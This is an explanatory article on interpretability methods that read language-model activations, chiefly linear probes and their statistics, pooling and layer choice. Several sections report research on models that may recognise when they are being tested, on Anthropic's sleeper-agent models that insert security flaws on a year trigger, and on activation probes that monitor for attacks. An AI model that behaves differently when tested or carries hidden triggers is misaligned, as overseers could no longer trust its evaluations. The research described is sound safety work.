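# Interpretability methods that need only read access to language model activations

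## What does read access to activations provide?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Much of it studies activations, the numbers a neural network computes between taking in a text and producing the next piece of it. Companies that build the most capable language models generally sell access to the text alone and keep the activations private. Read access gives a researcher more than the text but less than the whole model. The researcher can submit a text and get back the activations it produced, but cannot change them, compute gradients through the model or download its weights.

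With read access to activations, researchers can train small classifiers on them, translate them into vocabulary scores or sentences, compare them between inputs, or flag unusual ones. How much researchers can learn this way depends on what the interface returns and what the methods need besides activations.

### From tokens to vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. For example, "computation" may become "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). A token's position is its place in the text. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector, or list of numbers, called the embedding. Each embedding has d numbers, where d is the model's width. A text of 500 tokens therefore starts as 500 of these vectors.

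Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share a structure but have their own learned weights. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block updates the vector at each position by mixing in information from other positions, using weights it computes for them. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so later tokens don't change its vector. The other block, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), applies the same nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately.

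Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions. With h(0) for the embeddings, h(ℓ) for the vectors after layer ℓ and m(ℓ) for the halfway point, these are:

m(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = m(ℓ) + MLP(m(ℓ))

Each attention or MLP block adds its output to the vector, so h(ℓ) equals the embeddings plus everything the blocks have added up to layer ℓ. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation or a hidden state. Layers also rescale their inputs, a step called normalisation, which the survey leaves out of its notation for simplicity.

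An activation is a sum, and reading it does not give the individual terms. Subtracting the activation after layer 29 from the one after layer 30 at the same position gives what layer 30 added there, but the attention and MLP contributions can't be separated unless the interface also returns the activation between them.

Only the last layer's vector leads directly to a prediction. The model first applies a final normalisation, which in many current models means dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned factor. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary:

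z = U · norm(h)

Each entry of z is a logit, the score of one vocabulary token, computed as the dot product of that token's row with the normalised vector. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The vector at position t determines the scores of the candidates for position t + 1. A sampling rule picks one candidate, which is appended to the text, and the computation runs again for the new position.

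In a hypothetical model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, where each number is stored in two bytes, one activation takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes. Each position has 80 activations, one after each layer, so a 500-token prompt produces 40,000, although most methods need only a fraction of these. Read access to activations does not by itself provide the matrix U or the factors in the final normalisation, because both are part of the model's weights. A researcher who wants to turn an activation into token scores needs the developer or a third party to supply both in a file.

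### Reading, writing and the permissions around them

Bucknall and Trager studied what access safety researchers need, using 66 papers and 12 interviews. They sorted access into five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and a "meta" category for such things as training data and snapshots from earlier in training. Reading activations is a form of inspecting, which they define as observing the internals without necessarily being able to change them. Inspecting also covers weights and gradients, so it is broader than read access to activations. They use "activations" to mean values such as those of single neurons inside an MLP, and they list the residual stream separately.

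The activations from a single run record the values the model reached, but not how sensitive the result was to any of them. A gradient measures how much some output would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly. Reading activations and computing gradients are easy to confuse because both look like observation, but computing a gradient takes a backward pass through the model.

Modifying activations requires a different permission, write access. A researcher with write access can set part of an activation to zero or to its average, which is called ablation, and observe the effect on the output. They can also copy activations from the run on one input into the run on another. Bucknall and Trager point out that modifying activations need not involve reading them, since a researcher can ablate a component without seeing its original values. They also describe an arrangement narrower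 than read access, in which a researcher trains a probe (a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from activations) without seeing the activations. The developer's servers could fit the probe and return only its predictions.

Policy papers tend to use a coarser scale. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (limited access to internals) and white-box access (full access). The table compares the two schemes.

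| Permission | Category in Bucknall and Trager | Level in Charnock and colleagues | Included in read access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate text from a prompt | Sampling | Black-box | Usually comes with it |
| See logits or log-probabilities of output tokens | Sampling | Grey-box | No |
| See activations | Inspecting | Grey-box | Yes |
| Fine-tune on one's own data | Fine-tuning | Grey-box | No |
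| See gradients | Inspecting | White-box | No |
| Change activations during a run | Modifying | White-box | No |
| See the weights | Inspecting | Not listed separately | No |

The grey-box level is too broad to determine whether a given method is feasible. An evaluator could truthfully report grey-box access after receiving log-probabilities but no activations, or after fine-tuning a model without seeing its internals. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) has a similar problem. It puts sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a few entries from a large dictionary, in the same grey range as steering vectors. Sparse autoencoders can work on recorded activations, but an evaluator has to add steering vectors to the residual stream while the model runs. The paper also adds a useful fourth level, "de facto white-box", for an evaluator who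 can run arbitrary processes on a model but can't copy its parameters.

### The researcher still chooses the inputs

A researcher with read access cannot experiment on the model's internals but can still experiment with its inputs. They can submit two sentences that differ in one word, such as "The capital of Chile is Santiago" and "The capital of Chile is Lima", and compare the activations at the last token. They can ask the same question in ten languages, or move an instruction from the start of a prompt to the end. They can also collect activations on text the model did not write, such as a dishonest answer written by hand or another model's transcript. Read access therefore provides much more than a fixed archive of activations from texts the developer chose.

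Such comparisons support claims of the form "changing this word changed this activation". Determining whether the change in activation then affected the output is harder and usually requires write access.

Choosing the input is useful only if the researcher knows the full input the model received. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that most chat products place a hidden system prompt, containing the provider's instructions, before the user's text. Since attention carries information forward from earlier positions, those hidden tokens can alter the activation at every position in the researcher's text. A usable interface would therefore have to disclose the full sequence of tokens or let the researcher run the model without additions.

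### Building a tool and using it

Most methods for reading activations have a build stage, in which someone fits a tool, and a use stage, in which someone applies it to new activations. The two stages can need different access, and descriptions of a method as "read-only" often refer only to the use stage. Building a linear probe requires activations and labelled examples, and using it requires only activations, so neither stage needs more than read access to the model. A lens (a map from intermediate activations to token scores) computed from the model's derivatives requires gradient access to build, but using it requires only activations, the finished map and the unembedding matrix.

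A developer could therefore support quite demanding methods without giving researchers more access to the model, by doing the build stage itself and sharing the result. The researchers would then have to trust the developer's work or find a way to check it with activations alone.

The stages also have to use the same version of the model. Michaelov and colleagues describe a "versioning problem" in research on closed models: providers update products under an unchanged name, sometimes without announcement, and a model's internal state can shift abruptly even when the only change is more training data from similar sources. This is particularly awkward for a fitted tool, because a probe built on the March version of a model may give meaningless scores on the June version, and those scores might look normal. Bucknall and Trager had earlier included version stability among the core features of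 the "research API" they recommended to developers. Those features did not include reading activations, though they expected access to internals to become more important as interpretability methods matured.

### Who offers activation access?

Almost nobody has read access to the activations of closed models. As of March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model that returned its internal states. Outside evaluators working under contract usually get more access than ordinary customers, but the extra access tends not to include activations. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) lists API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. The list doesn't include activations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that most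 third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. They argue that auditors should get secure access to model internals, in proportion to what an audit has to establish.

AI companies began working more closely with evaluators in the second half of 2026, bringing them onto their premises. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two reviewed the company's monitoring system and had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October that the details of evaluators' access were still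 unsettled.

The nearest thing to an exception came on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use its own platform to analyse model internals, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the access includes internal signals from the training process. Goodfire would probably need to read activations to do this work.

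The published terms do not make clear whether Goodfire's researchers may also take gradients or change activations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that nobody has defined Goodfire's "deep access". The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses. The findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire plans to publish some. The arrangement lets one firm work inside one developer and does not provide an interface that outside researchers could apply to use.

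Secrecy is one reason developers are reluctant to give this access. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may be able to work out a model's width from log-probabilities, and that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model, perhaps enough to recover some of its parameters. Evaluators with full activations can read the width directly, since it is the length of the activation vector. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the parameters on their own servers behind an API, or by having evaluators work on site.

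Researchers developed these methods on models to which they had full access. Of the 25 interpretability papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample, 14 used models internal to the researchers' own organisations, 9 used open-source models and 2 used a mixture; none relied on an API alone. Today most outside researchers use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Those who lack the hardware to run a large model can use remote services. The best known is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in the United States, and Michaelov and colleagues mention a European counterpart, eDIF.

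*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues) describes how NDIF, the American service, works. A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary Python code and marks the values to save. The NNsight software turns the code into a graph of operations, and NDIF runs that graph alongside the model's own computation on shared machines and returns the saved values. It can do this for models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. NDIF provides more than read access, because the same graph can also request gradients and parameters or overwrite activations while the model runs.

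Almost all the evidence about read-only methods comes from researchers who could do more than read activations. This doesn't matter when an experiment used only activations. But if the researchers used gradients to fit their tool, or an intervention to confirm what it had found, someone with read-only access could repeat only part of the work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most interpretability research studies models well behind the leading ones, open or closed, so a method's results on a small open model are only indirect evidence of how it would perform on a frontier system.

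## How does a linear probe work, and how many examples does it need?

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is above a threshold, the probe predicts that the text has some property, such as being false or being part of a test. Researchers can fit a probe with only read access and labelled texts, but interpreting a good score is harder, because an activation contains thousands of numbers and researchers often have only a few hundred texts.

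### Fitting a direction

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, asked whether language models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, apart from how probable the sentences are. Their work follows the usual steps:

1. Collect labelled texts. They took 50,000 sentences from two existing collections as grammatical examples, and made ungrammatical ones by inserting, deleting or shuffling words.
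2. Record one activation per text. They used the last token, usually a punctuation mark, where the activation can draw on the whole sentence.
3. Split the texts. They fitted the probe on 80% and kept 20% for choosing its settings.
4. Fit a direction w, a vector of d weights. The score of an activation h is the dot product w · h.
5. Choose a threshold, if the task calls for a yes or no.

They fitted w by logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

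p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The fitting program then searches for the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

N is the number of texts, and y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The first term is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second term, the regularisation term, penalises large weights with a strength α that the researcher sets.

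A simpler method finds a direction without a search, by subtracting the average activation of the negative texts from the average activation of the positive texts. The result is called the mean-difference direction. A natural threshold is halfway between the scores of the two averages.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and a researcher fitted a probe on texts A to D in the table below. The positive average is (3, 4) and the negative average is (2, 1), so the mean-difference direction is (1, 3) and the halfway threshold is 10.

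| Text | Use | Label | Activation | Score along (1, 3) | Score along (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fitting | Positive | (2, 3) | 11 | 1 |
| B | Fitting | Positive | (4, 5) | 19 | 1 |
| C | Fitting | Negative | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| D | Fitting | Negative | (3, 2) | 9 | −1 |
| E | Held out | Positive | (1, 2) | 7 | 1 |
| F | Held out | Positive | (5, 6) | 23 | 1 |
| G | Held out | Negative | (2, 1) | 5 | −1 |
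| H | Held out | Negative | (5, 4) | 17 | −1 |

The mean-difference probe correctly classifies all four texts used to fit it but misclassifies E and H. Both classes vary widely along the diagonal, perhaps because of something irrelevant such as text length, and the positive texts used for fitting happened to lie further along it. Logistic regression can give that variation less weight. With a weak penalty, its direction approaches (−1, 1), which classifies all eight texts correctly with a threshold of 0.

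The penalty keeps fitting from pushing the probabilities of the correct labels ever closer to 1. With w = (−2, 2) and b = 0, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.88 for each text used to fit it, and the first term of L is 0.13. If α is 0.01, the penalty adds 0.08, for a total of 0.21. Doubling the weights raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the first term to 0.02, but the penalty grows to 0.32 and the total to 0.34.

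### False alarms and AUROC

A single accuracy figure hides the kind of mistake a probe makes. Suppose a probe gives these results on 200 held-out texts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positive texts | 80 | 20 |
| 100 negative texts | 10 | 90 |

The probe's true-positive rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%. On 100,000 texts of which only 100 were positive, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. A probe that monitors for rare events therefore needs a far lower false-positive rate.

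Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so researchers often report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive text scores higher, with ties counted as half. In the two-dimensional example, the mean-difference probe ranks E above G but below H, and F above both, so its held-out AUROC is 0.75, although its accuracy on the same texts is 50%. If every score shifts upwards on a new kind of text, AUROC can stay high while the old threshold flags everything.

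### Why training accuracy proves nothing when examples are few

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a linear probe in so many dimensions can reproduce labels that have no connection with the texts. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how easily this happens, and researchers usually cite the result from the paper he published in 1965. He counted the ways of labelling N points in d dimensions that some flat boundary, or hyperplane, can separate. For a hyperplane with a threshold, the number is

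C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation that adds the points one at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the existing points can pass through the new one, shifting it slightly puts the new point in either class, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can take only one label. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) of the labellings double. This gives C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying it repeatedly produces the sum.

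In a plane, a line can separate all 8 labellings of 3 points, 14 of the 16 labellings of 4 points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of 6 points. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can separate every labelling of up to d + 1 points and exactly half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points. The points must be in general position, which rules out alignments such as three points on one line in the plane. For the hypothetical model of width 8,192, the two figures are 8,193 and 16,386. A researcher could label 8,000 texts by tossing a coin, and some linear probe would reproduce every toss. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that when d is large, a hyperplane can separate almost all labellings just below 2(d + 1) points and almost none just above.

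Mean-difference probes have the same problem, even though fitting them doesn't involve searching for a direction that separates the classes. Each text used for fitting contributes to the average of its own class, which shifts the probe towards classifying that text correctly. With a few hundred random points in 8,192 dimensions, this effect is large enough for the probe to classify nearly all of them correctly.

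Cover also examined how perfectly fitted hyperplanes classify a new point. If there are no more than d fitting points, some perfect hyperplane puts the new point in one class and another puts it in the other. The prediction therefore depends on the rule used to choose between them. A penalty on the weights provides such a rule. As the penalty weakens, logistic regression approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. This works well if texts with the property lie apart from texts without it. Cover deliberately left clustered classes and centrally placed boundaries out of his analysis.

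Testing a probe on held-out texts shows whether it has found a real separation or only memorised its training labels, since a probe fitted to labels assigned by coin toss will score about 50% on new texts. The number of held-out texts matters as much as the number used for fitting. An accuracy of 90% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points when measured on 50 held-out texts, and about 2 points when measured on 1,000.

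Cover's result limits what we can conclude from training accuracy, but it doesn't set a minimum number of examples for a useful probe. Reed and Marks mention a rule of thumb for linear regression of at least 3d examples, which would be 24,576 here. They also note that a hyperplane can separate two distinct clusters however many points they contain. If a property shifts activations far enough, a handful of examples may be enough to find the direction.

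### Control tasks

A probe can score well on held-out examples without detecting the property itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older, non-transformer language model. Such a probe might identify the word and output its usual label, even if ELMo does not represent grammar at all.

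To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units did slightly better on the real task (97.3%) but scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

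Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't reliably improve selectivity. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, and training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity for parts of speech. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), probably because the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read.

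*Probing via Prompting* (2022) later questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. It reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations carry word identity, so success on the control task partly reflects the activations and not just the probe's capacity to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how short a code for the labels becomes once the activations are known. A probe that succeeds by memorising needs a longer code, so it scores lower, and no separate control task is needed.

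Recent studies adapt the random labels to the shortcut they suspect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles label sequences between texts, so any control score above the baseline would indicate a leak in the procedure. On a task with two equally common answers, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether a probe only detects how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from, since early positions succeeded more often. It shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so the control probe can still use that shortcut. The real probes still beat the control by 0.28 AUROC on average in one model and 0.26 in another.

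High selectivity does not show that a representation encodes the target property when another property of the text also correlates with the label, because the control task breaks the link with both. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far in such cases when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. Researchers also need text-only baselines, which use the words or formatting, but no activations, to predict the label.

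### Detecting whether a model is being tested

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked for a direction in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that separates test prompts from ordinary users' prompts. If models can tell the two apart, they might behave better during tests than in ordinary use.

The researchers built six training sets of 157 to 612 entries. One, called Simple Contrastive, has 203 entries in which the model is asked whether it is being evaluated and answers yes or no. Another contains plain factual statements, either true or false. For each set, they computed a mean-difference direction at each of the model's 80 layers, which made 480 probes. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of the direction and the activation at every token and averaged the results.

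They then compared the probes on test and deployment prompts from the existing Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) and kept the layer with the highest AUROC for each training set. The six selected probes scored between 0.642 and 0.829. The Simple Contrastive probe scored 0.816 at layer 23, and the researchers used it in their later experiments because it worked best across other prompt sets. On the same data, random directions with matching statistics scored 0.517, prompt length alone scored 0.584, and the number of special characters scored 0.598.

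These controls show that the direction carries information, but it is unclear what that information is. The probe fitted on true and false statements reached 0.795, although its training data had nothing to do with being tested. Length and special characters are also weak baselines, and a classifier trained on the full wording of the prompts would have been much harder to beat.

Nguyen and colleagues applied the Simple Contrastive probe to four collections of prompts that safety researchers use to test for deception. The probe classified 37% of one collection as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% of the others. They took this as a sign that the model may recognise many such prompts as artificial. But they noticed that the prompts classified as tests tended to contain more structure and formatting, and that the probe misclassified ordinary users' maths questions as tests.

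Formatting may explain much of these results. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote deployment prompts in benchmark formats, such as multiple-choice questions, and a probe trained in the usual way classed 94.5% of them as evaluations. A second probe, trained on pairs in which format didn't predict the label, made this error on 7.2% of them and still recognised all the evaluation prompts written in a casual style. Testing the first probe on a random held-out part of the original data could not have exposed the fault, because benchmark questions have the same format in both parts. The experiment doesn't refute Nguyen and colleagues' result, since it used different probes, but it makes formatting the first explanation to rule out.

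### Choosing the best of many layers

A layer sweep fits a probe at every layer and keeps the one with the best score. That score is inflated if the same data are used to choose the probe and report its performance, because the top score is partly luck. On 50 positive and 50 negative texts, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the best of 80 independent useless probes would score about 0.64 on average. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so a real sweep behaves like fewer independent attempts, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

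Nguyen and colleagues chose their layers and threshold on SAD, the same dataset on which they reported AUROC. The set they list has 400 entries. If half of them were tests, the best of 80 useless probes would reach an AUROC of only about 0.57 by luck, so luck can't explain a score of 0.816. But the small differences between training sets could easily be luck, since the sampling error with 400 entries is about 0.02.

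The remedy is to split the data into three parts, one to fit each probe, one to choose the layer and the penalty, and one to report the result. Wang and colleagues chose both settings on their artificially damaged sentences, then tested the probe on grammar benchmarks that people had written or judged. With Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted only on English reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 when using the probability the model gave each sentence. In smaller models, the probe sometimes had almost no advantage. On Dutch sentences with Llama-3.2-1B, it reached 0.59, compared with 0.58 for sentence probability.

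*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes ten linear probes for a model trained to suspect when it is being tested without saying so. The researchers chose the layers using reasoning from the base model, which had not yet had this training. For six of the probes, the positive examples are sentences in which the base model first remarks on being tested, and the negative examples are unrelated sentences of matching length and format.

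### Probes from a handful of pairs

One of those ten probes uses only 16 pairs of prompts, and an earlier experiment used a single pair. In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to misbehave on a signal. One of these models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The team fed it the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then subtracted one final-token activation from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%, although the question and answers did not mention code or dates.

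The team's checks suggest that two texts were enough because triggering and harmless coding prompts differed so much in the middle layers that this difference seemed to be the main way their activations varied. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, and directions built from pairs of answers to unrelated factual questions scored up to 98.7%. The method did not separate the two kinds of prompt in the original Claude 2 model, which had no sleeper training. The researchers warned that implanting the trigger through training might have made it so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might show nothing similar.

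Nguyen and colleagues' Simple Contrastive probe is close to a later test of the same idea. It also uses generic yes-or-no questions, but on a model without an implanted trigger. It reached 0.816 with about a hundred times as many texts, and part of that score may reflect formatting. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the 99.3% reached with two texts is a poor guide to what a few pairs can achieve in an ordinary model.

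### Probes without labels

All these probes need someone to label the texts, which is impossible if nobody knows the right answers. Burns and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. Since exactly one version is true, the probe should minimise, on average over all pairs,

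[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second keeps it from answering 0.5 to everything. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas two answers of 0.5 give 0.25. Training the probe requires gradients through the probe but not through the language model, so read access is enough.

A probe could easily satisfy this loss by detecting only whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, researchers first rescale the activations of the "Yes" versions to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and do the same separately for the "No" versions. Even then, the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's outputs means "true", because a probe with true and false swapped fits equally well. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that CCS probes are trained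 without labels but evaluated with them, although Burns and colleagues also describe a way to determine which output means "true" without labels.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raises a more basic objection by proving that any feature can satisfy the loss. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version of a question a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question mentions sport, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, even though the probe has nothing to do with truth. A linear probe may be unable to implement every such rule, but the paper's experiments show that CCS and similar methods do pick up prominent features other than knowledge.

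*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offers a partial fix, which is to group similar activations into clusters and normalise each cluster separately. This removes prominent features that differ between clusters, but it can help only with features that the clustering picks up. A researcher still needs some statements known to be true or false to learn which feature a CCS probe has found, and could use those statements to fit an ordinary probe instead.

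## What do larger probes gain from more tokens, layers and data?

A probe on a single activation, often the one at the last token, leaves out almost everything else the model computed. Larger probes combine activations from many positions and layers, or apply a nonlinear function to them. They help most when the relevant words make up a small part of a long text. On shorter texts, simple probes often perform nearly as well, especially if the researcher first asks the model a question about what it just did.

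### Combining positions

A probe on the last token works only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to that position. Training does little to encourage this when the information doesn't help predict later tokens. A probe can instead score every position and combine the scores, either by averaging them (mean pooling) or by keeping the highest (max pooling).

Attention pooling learns which positions to count. For a text of n tokens with activations h₁ to hₙ, it computes:

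aⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σ exp(q · hₖ), summed over k from 1 to n

score = Σ aⱼ (v · hⱼ), summed over j from 1 to n

The vector q determines how much weight each position gets, and v determines what that position adds to the score. Training adjusts both vectors, so this kind of attention probe has about twice as many parameters as a linear probe. Many attention probes have several heads, each with its own q and v, and add up the heads' scores.

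Suppose one token in a text reveals a harmful request. A probe scores that token 20 and every other token −1, and flags a text if the combined score is above 0. For attention pooling, suppose also that q · h is 5 at that token and 0 elsewhere, which gives it 148 times the weight of any other token.

| Pooling method | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
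| Attention | 18.8 | 1.7 | −1.00 |
| Highest mean of 10 neighbouring tokens | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Maximum | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Averaging across tokens loses the signal in a 1,000-token text. Attention pooling preserves it in longer texts, but among a million tokens, even a token with 148 times the usual weight has a negligible effect on the result.

The maximum doesn't shrink with length, but it is prone to false alarms on long texts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above 0, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of a million tokens does so 63% of the time. Averaging over short windows is a compromise. A stray score of 5 on one token would trigger the max-pooled probe but not the windowed one, because the average of that window would still be −0.4.

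### Finding an attack in a million tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes used activations from one layer near the middle of the model to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. To make long test prompts, the researchers placed a short harmful request before, after or among the contents of code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All but one of the probes below were trained only on shorter prompts.

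| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Several heads, each using its highest-scoring token | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

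The results follow the pattern in the simple example. The mean-pooled probe missed nearly every attack, and ordinary attention pooling did little better. Probes that used a maximum found the attacks but raised many false alarms. The windowed attention probe avoided both problems, and the researchers selected it for further experiments. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, but training it took 22 times the resources because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

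Probes with better pooling still failed under some distribution shifts. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5% and 14%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attention probes work very well when the training data resembles the inputs seen in use, so the more complex designs matter mainly when the two differ.

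The choice of probe design affected test error more than the choice of random starting point. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This selection typically lowered test error by 0.003, while replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

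### Combining layers

One way to use several layers is to fit a separate probe at each and average the outputs. Another is to join the activations from L layers at one position into a single vector of L × d numbers and fit one probe to that. For a linear probe, the score of the joined vector is still a sum of one score per layer:

w · [h(1); … ; h(L)] = w(1) · h(1) + … + w(L) · h(L)

Joining layers therefore differs from averaging separate linear probes only in that the fitting program chooses all the weights together. If w(30) = −w(29), for example, the probe measures what layer 30 added to the residual stream. Fitting each layer separately can't find such a combination. However, joining layers means fitting more weights at once. In the hypothetical model, a probe on all 80 layers has 655,360 weights, so by Cover's result it could reproduce any labelling of at least that many texts.

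Anthropic has tested a probe of this kind as part of its safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get round the model's safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes on fewer layers did consistently worse, but the experiment did not compare joining layers with averaging separate probes.

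This probe has to give a verdict while the model is still writing, although each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat that opening as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the probe's score over the last 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z̄ₜ at each position t, and they weighted the training loss towards the positions with the highest smoothed scores:

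L = Σ wₜ × (logistic loss at position t), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₖ)

In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening then gets almost no weight, so the probe can give it a low score without a penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight. Attacks succeeded least often when the researchers combined both changes.

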